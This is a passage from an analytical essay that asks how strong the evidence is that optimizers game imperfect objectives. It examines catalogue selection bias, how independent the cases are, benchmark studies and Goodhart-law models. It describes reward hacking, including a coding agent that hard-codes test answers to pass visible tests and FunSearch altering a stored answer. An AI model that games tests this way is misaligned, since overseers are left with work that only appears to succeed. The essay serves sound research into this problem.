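The last fraction is how much more plausible the general claim was than its rival before anyone looked at the record. The record can change that ratio only if it is more likely under one claim than under the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers had run 20,000 experiments with imperfect objectives by 2020. If one in a hundred led to gaming, there would be 200 cases, and if half did, there would be 10,000. A list of 60 vivid stories would be easy to compile in either case, so the mere existence of the list hardly helps to show which rate is right.

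At least three rival explanations are worth considering. One is careless specification, the view that the classical researchers wrote hasty objectives for cheap experiments and that more careful people would have avoided most of the trouble. On this view, the cases are mainly evidence about designers, and gaming should stop once a designer knows about the loophole and tries to close it. We can test that prediction against the record.

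Lehman and colleagues describe a case that partly contradicts this prediction. Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. He paused the system at every mutation, timed the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. Certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some organisms passed the test and replicated faster afterwards.

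Ofria knew what he was guarding against by his second attempt, so carelessness is a poor explanation for its failure. He eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. That fix lasted, which is slight evidence against the general claim, unless a stronger search would have found a way around it.

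Another rival explanation is that the exploits come from quirks of a few environments, such as video games with endlessly renewable rewards and simulators with rough physics. Peter Whidden, for example, trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before, hoping that it would explore. It stopped in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing slightly different pictures. Dharna and colleagues attribute the trap to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation and an agent that saw raw pixels. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. If most exploits depend on coincidences of this kind, they could be numerous in the catalogues but rare across the tasks people might set. The accidental radio and the aircraft brake count against the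 narrowest version of this explanation, since neither came from a game and the radio did not come from a simulator.

The third rival explanation is selective reporting, meaning that the record looks as it does because people noticed and retold the runs that went strangely. The three explanations can all be partly true, and a mixture of them predicts the record better than any one alone. Selective reporting is the hardest to test by studying the cases, because it concerns experiments that never became cases.

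## How were the cases collected, and what is missing?

The catalogues mostly describe how their cases were collected, and these methods show which experiments could have been included.

### Three ways to make a catalogue

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the mailing lists of digital evolution researchers and received about 90. Researchers whose fitness functions had worked as planned had nothing to send. Those with a good story had a reason to write it up, because everyone behind a selected story became a co-author. The first version of their paper, from March 2018, printed 27 of the anecdotes, and the 2020 journal version has 32. Lehman and colleagues call it a "greatest hits" collection.

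Most of the exploits are in two of the collection's four groups, misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging. The other two groups contain solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations and solutions that resemble something in nature. Because these also took up space, an ordinary exploit that wasted somebody's afternoon was probably left out.

Krakovna asked only for cases of specification gaming. She merged several existing lists, including one at the end of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, and added a public form for submitting cases. Her list had 30 entries when she announced it in April 2018 and about 60 two years later, when she and colleagues published their essay. A copy archived in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, the newest from 2021. In AI Impacts' undated *Interview with Victoria Krakovna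 on the strength of the evidence*, she speaks of over 70 examples. Fourteen of the 62 archived entries come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, and ten are credited at least partly to Branwen, so other people had already selected more than a third of the list.

Dharna and colleagues published 26 anecdotes. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from interviews and publications, some with details confirmed by the people involved. The collection leaves out most staged tests, in which someone builds a situation to see whether a model will misbehave, and keeps to surprises that turned up while researchers were working on something else. This rule is sensible because otherwise the number of cases would partly reflect how many people were looking for them. Like the 2018 collection, it includes successes such as Move 37. Lehman and Krakovna both co-wrote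 it, so the three catalogues share compilers as well as some cases.

### What sixty cases can establish

Let $N$ be the number of experiments with imperfect objectives, $g$ the fraction in which the optimizer gamed the objective, and $r$ the fraction of those that reached a catalogue. The number of recorded cases is then

$$n = N\,g\,r,$$

and $n$ is the only one of the four that anybody knows. Suppose there were 10,000 experiments and 60 recorded cases. If researchers reported every case of gaming, the gaming rate was 0.6 percent. If they reported one case in a hundred, it was 60 percent. If they reported one in 167, nearly every experiment ended in gaming. The list looks exactly the same each time.

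A longer list would not help much. Doubling it to 120 cases would raise the lowest possible rate from 0.6 to 1.2 percent and leave the highest at 100 percent. The overlap between two catalogues can't reliably show how many cases exist either, because Krakovna's list copied entries from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Ecologists sometimes estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many turn up in both of two separate catches, but that method requires the catches to be independent.

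The catalogues show that some optimizers game some objectives, but they don't establish whether most do. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, calls the empirical evidence of specification gaming strong, and Krakovna says the same in the interview. They are right if they mean that gaming happens in many kinds of system.

### Which exploits get into the record

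The reporting rate $r$ also varies by type of exploit. Researchers retell the funny ones. According to Lehman and colleagues, most of the stories in their field spread by word of mouth, told for laughs in research groups and talks. Routine exploits tend to go unreported, because an exploit usually means that the experiment failed to answer its question, so the researcher fixes the bug, reruns the experiment and publishes the second result.

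A made-up example shows how much this could distort the picture. Suppose experiments produced 550 amusing exploits and 5,000 dull ones, and a catalogue included one in ten of the amusing exploits but only one in a thousand of the dull ones. The catalogue would contain 55 amusing exploits and five dull ones. Its readers would think exploits were usually ingenious and bizarre, when about nine in ten were dull.

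There is some direct evidence that cases go missing. The archived list's entry for the block-flipping robot arm, a standard example, describes only the flip. But Branwen quotes a passage in which the original researchers mention two other failures in the same sentence as the flip. In one, the arm learned a grip that was no use for stacking. In the other, which is at least as clear an exploit as the flip, the arm did not stack the blocks at all, because it would have stopped earning the reward for grasping before it earned the reward for stacking.

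The archived list's entry for the Atari game Elevator Action is a similar case. The agent stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the same enemy for a small reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) notes that the study behind this entry reported such loops in two other games, which the list leaves out. The paper also describes the loops as sub-optimal. If that means a better player would have scored more, the agent's search was weak and the entry should not count as an exploit.

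A few other entries are doubtful. In one, computer-controlled enemies in the space game Elite Dangerous acquired extremely powerful weapons, apparently through a networking fault, and nothing in the entry suggests a search for a high score. In another, an agent made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, but according to the list, this may be an intended feature.

The people running the experiments must also have missed some exploits. Feldt checked his aircraft simulator because the scores were too good for such a hard problem. If the number overflow had improved them by only five percent, he might not have looked. The known exploits would therefore be larger and more blatant than the typical one.

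The omissions probably far outnumber the doubtful entries, so there were very likely far more than 60 cases of gaming before 2020. That doesn't mean gaming was common, because there were also many experiments.

### The neural network and the tanks

The best-known story of this general kind isn't on Krakovna's list. As the story goes, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on new ones. The photographer had taken the pictures with tanks in one kind of weather and those without in another, and the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

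Branwen and several others looked for the original source for more than five years and found only later authors citing one another. The versions differ in almost every detail. The tanks appear in sunshine in a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, but under cloud in a 2008 version by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Other versions are set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, with American tanks, Soviet tanks or plywood cut-outs.

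Branwen thinks the tank story probably began as a question. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. At the end, he suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone ever confirmed this. An Army project from the early 1960s roughly fits the description, and its leader, Laveen Kanal, remembered that the method worked well. His team's early studies had already described a way to remove overall brightness from the images. The Army then classified the final reports, so the team could not publish its results.

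The retellings also dropped caveats. The 1992 article calls the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year repeats it in nearly the same words and leaves out "legend".

Something very similar to the tank story did happen later to the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich. His team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and trained a classifier that did surprisingly well. It turned out to be using the patterns of bubbles in the alcohol, which differed from day to day, instead of the insects. So the tank story describes a real kind of failure but isn't itself an example of it. Anyone who estimates how common the failure is by adding up stories will have counted the tank story anyway, perhaps several times.

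The tank story is about unrepresentative data, although getting the right answers by the wrong route is much like exploiting a loophole. Unlike the tank story, most of the twelve cases described earlier were published by people who ran the experiment. The sources in the archived list are more mixed. It cites a tweet for a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back. It cites a forum comment, under an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees, for an image classifier that worked out the labels from where the files sat on a hard drive. Both stories may well be true, but even without entries like these, the list would still have dozens of others, which is plenty to show that gaming happens.

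### Studies with a denominator

To measure how often optimizers find loopholes, researchers have to decide in advance which experiments to count, and then report the ones where nothing went wrong as well. Pan and colleagues did this on a small scale in four simulated environments: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID-19, the Atari shooting game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. For each, they wrote a "true" reward, representing what a designer wants, and one or more flawed proxies, for nine proxies in all. They trained reinforcement learners on the proxy alone, then scored the results by the true reward.

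The proxies had three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. An "ontological" proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of journey time. A proxy with a scope flaw measures the right quantity in only part of the environment. For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes, mainly to test whether the true reward fell as the networks grew. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

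| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Misweighting | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No |
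| COVID-19 | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes |

It fell in five of the nine settings. The clearest example is the traffic setting, where the proxy rewarded average speed. Small networks steered the self-driving cars from a slip road onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road, leaving their passengers stranded. The many drivers already on the motorway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose. In four of the five settings, the behaviour changed abruptly once the networks passed a certain size.

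The proxies weren't absurd, since in most settings they were positively correlated with the true reward, even for some of the networks that gamed them. The true reward fell for only one of the four misweighted proxies but for four of the other five, so the type of flaw may matter, though nine settings are too few to be sure.

The nine proxies are also too few to give a general rate of gaming. Even if Pan and colleagues had drawn them at random from all the imperfect objectives that people write, five out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21 to 86 percent. But they made up the proxies themselves for a study of reward hacking, and a different team could have chosen nine that led to gaming every time or hardly ever.

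Even the figure of five depends on how one counts. In the Riverraid setting with a penalty for shooting, the true reward did not fall, so it counts as a "No". Yet some agents had found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing, and that is an exploit by any standard. The insulin result, conversely, is a doubtful case of failure. The larger networks did reduce the patient's medical risk, which the proxy rewarded, but they used more insulin and so cost more. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they defined the true reward as the expected cost to a patient who is short of money, but a patient with good insurance might consider the treatment excellent.

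Still, the four settings marked "No" are worth as much as the five marked "Yes", because the catalogues contain nothing like them.

More recent studies measure gaming by language models that write software. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to a complete operating system kernel. Each agent had a written specification and a set of visible tests, which check the required features one at a time. A hidden set of tests then checked whether the features worked in combination. For a database, for example, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test asks for both in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a sound program should pass both sets. The measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two pass rates,

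$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks that take fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks that take more than 25,000.

One of the agents, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored result. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

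That would fit in any of the catalogues. But Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from programs like a database that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its features had been built separately and could not share information. The database also scored highly without doing what its designer wanted, so it fits the definition of an exploit, though most programmers would just call it unfinished. Krakovna makes the same point about language models in the interview with AI Impacts, saying that it takes a judgement call to tell specification gaming from a lack of ability.

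Another experiment in the study suggests that lack of ability explains part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, so that the agents could see what they were getting wrong. For the database, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9. On several other tasks it hardly changed, and for the C compiler it grew by 25 points. If an agent still fails once the objective rewards the right thing, a loophole in the objective is no longer a good explanation. Lack of ability would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones.

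Other benchmarks count exploits directly, and their figures tend to be lower. Zhao and colleagues cite K. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models that can use software tools. It found that additional reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6 percent to 13.9 percent. Neither rate can be compared with a gap in test scores, and both depend on how many opportunities the benchmark's tasks offer for cheating.

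## How independent are the cases of one another?

Proponents of the general claim rely on both the number and the variety of the classical cases. The variety is weaker evidence if many of the experiments shared a simulator, a type of task or a design habit.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of uniform evidence. Philosophers of science call this principle the variety-of-evidence thesis. For example, readings of 39 degrees on two thermometers from different makers are better evidence of a fever than two such readings on one thermometer, because a fault in that thermometer would affect both.

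The thesis has exceptions. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann consider instruments that may be working or broken. Suppose an instrument works with probability $r$, and a broken one gives positive results at random, with probability $a$, whatever the truth. Two positive results from separate instruments multiply the odds on the hypothesis by

$$\left(\frac{r+(1-r)a}{(1-r)a}\right)^2,$$

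and two from the same instrument multiply them by

$$\frac{r+(1-r)a^2}{(1-r)a^2}.$$

If $r$ and $a$ are both 0.5, two positive results from separate instruments raise the odds of the hypothesis by a factor of 9, compared with 5 when both come from a single instrument. But if $r = 0.1$ and $a = 0.2$, the single instrument gives stronger evidence, with a factor of 3.8 compared with 2.4. A broken instrument would seldom give two positive results in a row by chance, so the repetition suggests that the instrument works.

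François Claveau replied in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013) that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. If a broken instrument gives the same answer every time, its second positive result adds nothing. With $r = 0.1$ and $a = 0.2$, the single instrument then gives a factor of only 1.6, and separate instruments again give stronger support. Claveau also found that when sources are partly dependent, more independence does not always mean more support. Jürgen Landes, in *Variety of Evidence* (2020), measured variety differently and also found that the thesis holds in many models but not all.

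Claveau's picture fits the classical cases better, because a bug in a simulator's collision code is present every time anyone runs the simulator.

Biologists met a similar problem with mathematical models. Richard Levins, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), proposed trusting a result if several models with different simplifications all lead to it. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." William Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) gives an example of this method failing. Models of group selection, which is evolution through competition between whole groups, had generally led to the conclusion that it hardly ever matters. Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that biased them against group selection. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) raised a more basic objection to Levins.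 They asked why agreement among models should count as evidence if all of them are false, and how anyone could tell whether the models are independent.

Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) offers a way around the second question. On his account, new evidence adds support if it rules out a particular rival explanation of the old evidence, even if the two are not fully independent. The botanist Robert Brown, for example, saw particles from pollen jiggling in water and wondered whether the motion was a sign of life. He tried powdered rock, and it jiggled too. That ruled out life as the cause, even though he used the same microscope. We can likewise ask which rival explanation each classical case rules out.

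### What the cases share

Krakovna's list is the largest of the catalogues, and the archived copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes each of its 62 entries in a sentence or two. The table below is a hand count of those entries, with each counted once by search method and setting. "Simulated mechanics" covers bodies, machines or atoms moving under simulated forces, except in video games. Some placements are judgement calls. For instance, the entry for a soccer-playing robot doesn't make clear whether the robot was simulated, so it is under "everything else".

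| Setting | Evolution | Reinforcement learning | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mechanics | 11 | 10 | 0 | 21 |
| Atari games | 2 | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Other video games | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Everything else | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 |
| Total | 26 | 29 | 7 | 62 |

Evolution and reinforcement learning both appear in every setting, so the entries don't all come from one kind of optimizer. The settings are much less varied, with about seven in ten entries coming from simulated mechanics or video games.

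The 62 entries come from about 52 separate projects, since some projects account for two or three entries. This is only a little double counting, but there are many looser connections among the entries.

Some experiments used the same simulator, but that doesn't always mean their exploits had the same cause. At least four entries involve MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics research. In one, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to climb on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Dharna and colleagues explain that the agents could apply force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The robot arm that flipped a toy block over also used MuJoCo, but its exploit needed no error in the physics.

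The Atari entries are more alike. Arcade games often award points for things a player can do repeatedly, and at least three of the eleven entries are endless loops. One agent kept a pinball rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch. Another found a way to stay in the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge and collect unlimited points. In Qbert, an evolved player lured an opponent off a cliff again and again, earning an extra life each time. Evolution and reinforcement learning both found loops, but the games' scoring rewarded loops.

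Designers also repeat one another's mistakes. A common one is to reward a learner for progress without penalising it for going back. In 1998 a learner riding a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles around the goal. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in the battle game StarCraft II. The agents earned reward for damaging the enemy's shields, which recovered over time, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of defeating the enemy.

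The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Let $\Phi(s)$ measure progress in state $s$. A designer who rewards only forward steps pays out

$$\sum_t \max\bigl(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),\, 0\bigr),$$

which grows with every lap of a circle. If the designer also subtracts reward for backward steps, the total for a complete lap is

$$\sum_t \bigl(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = 0.$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999) that extra rewards of essentially this second kind leave the best behaviour unchanged. So several cases that look different come from a single mistake, and their result provides a general fix for it.

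Ten entries are about bodies that walk, jump or swim. Half of these come from Sims and from two later projects that built on his work, Krcah's jumpers and Nick Cheney's soft robots. Lehman and colleagues report that Cheney's simulator saved computing time by taking larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved bodies of only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the floor between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back up, which added energy that let the creatures vibrate across the ground. Cheney's group fixed the problem by raising the minimum body size, adding damping and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

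Because of this line of descent, the five cases are not separate discoveries. But Krcah and Cheney could read about Sims's work and still ran into new exploits, so inexperience does not fully explain why exploits occur.

The people overlap too, both as compilers and as experimenters. Clune, who worked on the 2018 and 2026 collections, also took part in the soft robot project and in another experiment on the list. In that experiment, neural networks seemed to learn which foods were poisonous but had actually learned to reverse their last answer, because food and poison always alternated. Jan Leike, whom the list credits with five entries, co-wrote the essay by Krakovna and colleagues. Twelve of the 29 reinforcement learning entries come from OpenAI or DeepMind.

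Dharna and colleagues sent their request for stories through their own networks and on social media. They also approached people who had already told them a suitable story, for example "over drinks at a conference". They wanted surprises from AI "of any type", so their collection is varied partly because they looked for variety. Even so, it shows that exploits occur in many fields.

### How many cases is that?

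Statisticians have a way to discount evidence that comes in clusters, such as a survey of pupils from the same few schools. If $n$ cases fall into clusters of size $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster, the cases carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose that 60 cases fall into ten clusters of six, with a correlation of 0.5. Then

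$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{60}{1 + 5 \times 0.5} \approx 17.$$

The effective number of independent cases is 30 if the correlation within each cluster is 0.2, but it would be 10 if the cases in each cluster were exact copies of one another.

Nobody has measured the correlation between exploits, so these figures only illustrate the size of the problem. A cruder method that needs no correlation is to count all the entries from simulated mechanics as one case, all the Atari entries as another and all the other video games as a third. The remaining 19 entries come from 17 projects. Counting each project as one case brings the total to 20, a third of the number of entries on the list. This is harsh, because it treats an aircraft brake and a cluster of carbon atoms as the same case as Sims's creatures.

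The remaining projects might still have something in common, as climate models do. In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler found that 24 leading climate models carried about as much information as eight independent ones. Some of the models shared code or came from the same research centre, but that did not account for all of the similarity.

Even a weak correlation can produce a reduction this large. If we treat all 24 models as one cluster, the formula gives an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of eight when the correlation is only about 0.09. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 11 independent ones, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$ as the cluster grows. The classical cases all have at least one thing in common, since each reached the list because somebody found it worth retelling. If that makes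 them even slightly correlated, adding more cases will soon provide almost no new evidence.

Simulators can also have similar flaws without sharing code. Faulty collision handling helped Sims's jumpers, Cheney's soft robots and the hide-and-seek agents, all in different simulators. It probably also helped in NERO, a 2005 video game where robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up walls.

### The same exploit from different optimizers

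Dharna and colleagues base their conclusion about algorithms in general largely on two pairs of cases. In each pair, evolution produced a strange behaviour and reinforcement learning later produced a similar one.

*Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (Ha, 2018) describes a later case similar to Sims's falling creatures. Ha let a simulated two-legged walker learn the dimensions of its legs as well as how to move. In the main experiments, each dimension could change by at most 75 percent, and the walkers learned to hop or step across the ground. When Ha loosened the limits, an extremely tall walker emerged that fell over and landed at the exit.

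Ha took the idea of learning a body from research on artificial life, and he cites Sims. His learning method is also close to evolution. For each adjustable number $j$, such as the length of a leg, the method keeps a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$. It draws a population of $N = 192$ candidates from these, tests each candidate $w^i$ sixteen times to get an average score $R(w^i)$, and moves the mean in proportion to

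$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(w^i)\,\frac{w^i_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

The mean moves towards the high-scoring candidates, and the next generation comes from the new mean. Ha notes that some modern evolutionary methods are closely based on the same procedure, and he calls learning and evolution "two sides of the same coin."

The tasks were also similar, since both experiments rewarded travel over the ground, started with an upright body and let that body grow tall. A tall body can earn reward under those conditions by falling over, and any search that tries tall bodies is likely to discover this. Ha's walker shows that the exploit wasn't peculiar to Sims's program, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks in which nothing can fall over.

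The other pair, the six-legged robot that travelled upside down and the humanoid that moved on its hips, is weaker still. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, describe the humanoid's algorithm. It sorts behaviours into $M$ cells and looks for the best behaviour in each one, so it tries to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(\theta_i),$$

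where $\theta_i$ is the controller in cell $i$ and $f$ is its score, here mainly for speed. Reinforcement learning improves the controllers, but the overall scheme belongs to a family that, as Batra and colleagues explain, began with one other algorithm and MAP-Elites, the source of the six-legged robot's gaits. The inventors of MAP-Elites, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune, both co-wrote the 2018 collection.

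The two experiments even sorted behaviours by the same measure, the share of time that each foot spends on the ground:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \delta_i(s_t),$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 when foot $i$ touches the ground and 0 when it doesn't. The humanoid has two such numbers and the six-legged robot has six. In both experiments there is a cell in which every number is zero, and the algorithm's job is to find the fastest behaviour for that cell. A robot that keeps all its feet off the ground has to travel on some other part of its body. Neither team expected a solution, but both had set the problem.

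It is doubtful whether this is an exploit. Lehman and colleagues list the six-legged robot in their catalogue among the legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. Dharna and colleagues call the humanoid's gait an exploit in theirs, and cite the same behaviour of the six-legged robot as a similar case.

The similarity of the tasks explains both matches at least as well as a general property of optimization does. Other pairs are better evidence for such a property because their tasks differ too. Feldt's evolved aircraft brakes exploited a number overflow. According to Krakovna's list, a reinforcement learner also caused an overflow in 2021, while controlling a simulated cheetah rewarded for running fast. The two cases involved different optimizers, tasks and simulators.

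Another such pair involves tampering with the right answers. In the software repair experiment from 2010, an evolved program deleted the files that contained the right answers. More than a decade later, Google DeepMind built FunSearch, which uses a language model to write and revise programs for mathematical problems. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had located the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. Both systems evolve programs, but the 2010 system makes small random changes to existing code, while FunSearch uses a language model to propose changes. The clear similarity between the experiments is that the program under test could reach the answer.

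### Cases with little in common

A defender of the general claim can drop the virtual animals and the arcade games and still cite the accidental radio, the empty list and the hidden image data, which share almost none of the features described above.

This is a good reply, and Schupbach's approach shows why. The radio came from a real circuit, so faulty simulators can't be the whole explanation. The empty list came from a program that sorted numbers, with no physics, no game and no reward for partial progress. CycleGAN used neither evolution nor reinforcement learning. Each case rules out an alternative explanation that another dozen Atari games wouldn't, so a few such cases support the general claim more than the bulk of the list does.

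The list has only two entries about evolved circuits, though, the radio and an earlier circuit by Adrian Thompson, and both came from researchers at the University of Sussex. Thompson's circuit is also a doubtful exploit, because it did what it was supposed to do, which was to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The surprise was that it relied on parts not connected to the rest and worked only at the temperature of the laboratory.

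Every exploit needs both a flaw in the objective and a search that finds it, so no collection of exploits, however varied, can show how much each contributes. To find that out, we need experiments that keep the flawed objective the same and change the optimizer.

### One objective, three optimizers

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to optimize a language model against an imperfect score. Weight training changes the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Selection draws several answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Prompt editing changes the written instructions the model receives with each request.

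Wahi cites exploits of all three kinds. In one prompt-editing example, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects had not changed. Wahi says the examples are not a controlled comparison, because they come from studies with different tasks and judges. All three methods also operate on language models, so they are less varied than evolution, reinforcement learning and image translation.

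Wahi does make a controlled comparison, but with invented numbers. A model has five possible outputs, and two flawed scores stand in for their true quality:

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

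Score A greatly overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Score B greatly overrates a, the most common one. Before any optimization, the average true quality is 0.31.

The three methods give different results under score A. Selection first raises the true quality to 0.68, because drawing several answers makes c more likely to win. With more draws, e appears and wins nearly every time, and the true quality falls towards 0.10. With a simple stand-in for weight training, the true quality peaks at 0.67 and ends at 0.40. The stand-in for prompt editing can shift the probabilities only along one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. It ends at 0.60, almost double the starting quality, even though it uses the same flawed score that ruins selection.

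Under score B, all three optimizers make the output worse, and prompt editing ends at 0.04. These results have the same cause, because the flaw lies in an output the model already produces half the time. They are therefore not independent confirmation that every optimizer games a flawed objective.

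## Does theory show that any optimizer will exploit an imperfect objective?

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, so it could in principle establish a general claim that a list of cases can't. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, calls reward hacking the "inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". It argues that an objective squeezes many human concerns into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. The survey presents this as a hypothesis, and a tie alone would not establish it, because equal scores give an optimizer no reason to pick the worse behaviour.

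This idea is traditionally called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies how much worse the measure becomes, or under what conditions. Several groups have since tried to state the law mathematically, and their results depend heavily on what they assume about the errors in the measure.

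### The best of 1,000 candidates

The simplest model of an optimizer is one that looks at many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Let each candidate's score be

$$f = U + X,$$

where $U$ is its true value to the designer and $X$ is an error. Suppose that $U$ and $X$ are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winning score averages

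$$3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6.$$

True value and error vary equally, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3, half its score, but that is still better than about 99 percent of the candidates. A designer who could see the true values would have got 3.24.

A stronger search, over a million candidates, raises the winning score to about 6.9 and the winner's true value to about 3.4. Even a poor proxy helps, because the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average true value of $3.24\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true value. If the errors are three times as spread out as the true values, the correlation is about 0.32 and the winner's true value averages about 1.0.

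The errors need not be independent of the true values for this to work. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two vary together. If $a$ is the variance of the true value, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance, the average true value of the candidates that score above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The proof assumes $a > b$, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. More generally, $a + c$ is the covariance between score and true value. So if all the variables are normally distributed, selecting for a high score lowers true value on average only when the two were negatively correlated to begin with.

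All these objectives are imperfect, yet in this model a stronger optimizer keeps giving the designer something better.

### When the error can be enormous

If the true values stay normal but the error has a heavy tail, huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For example, the chance of an error larger than $x$ might be $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is then typically over 30, while hardly any true value is above 3. The candidate with the largest error usually wins, and its true value is close to a random draw. The winner's true value averages only about 0.08, compared with about 0.4 when picking the higher-scoring of two candidates.

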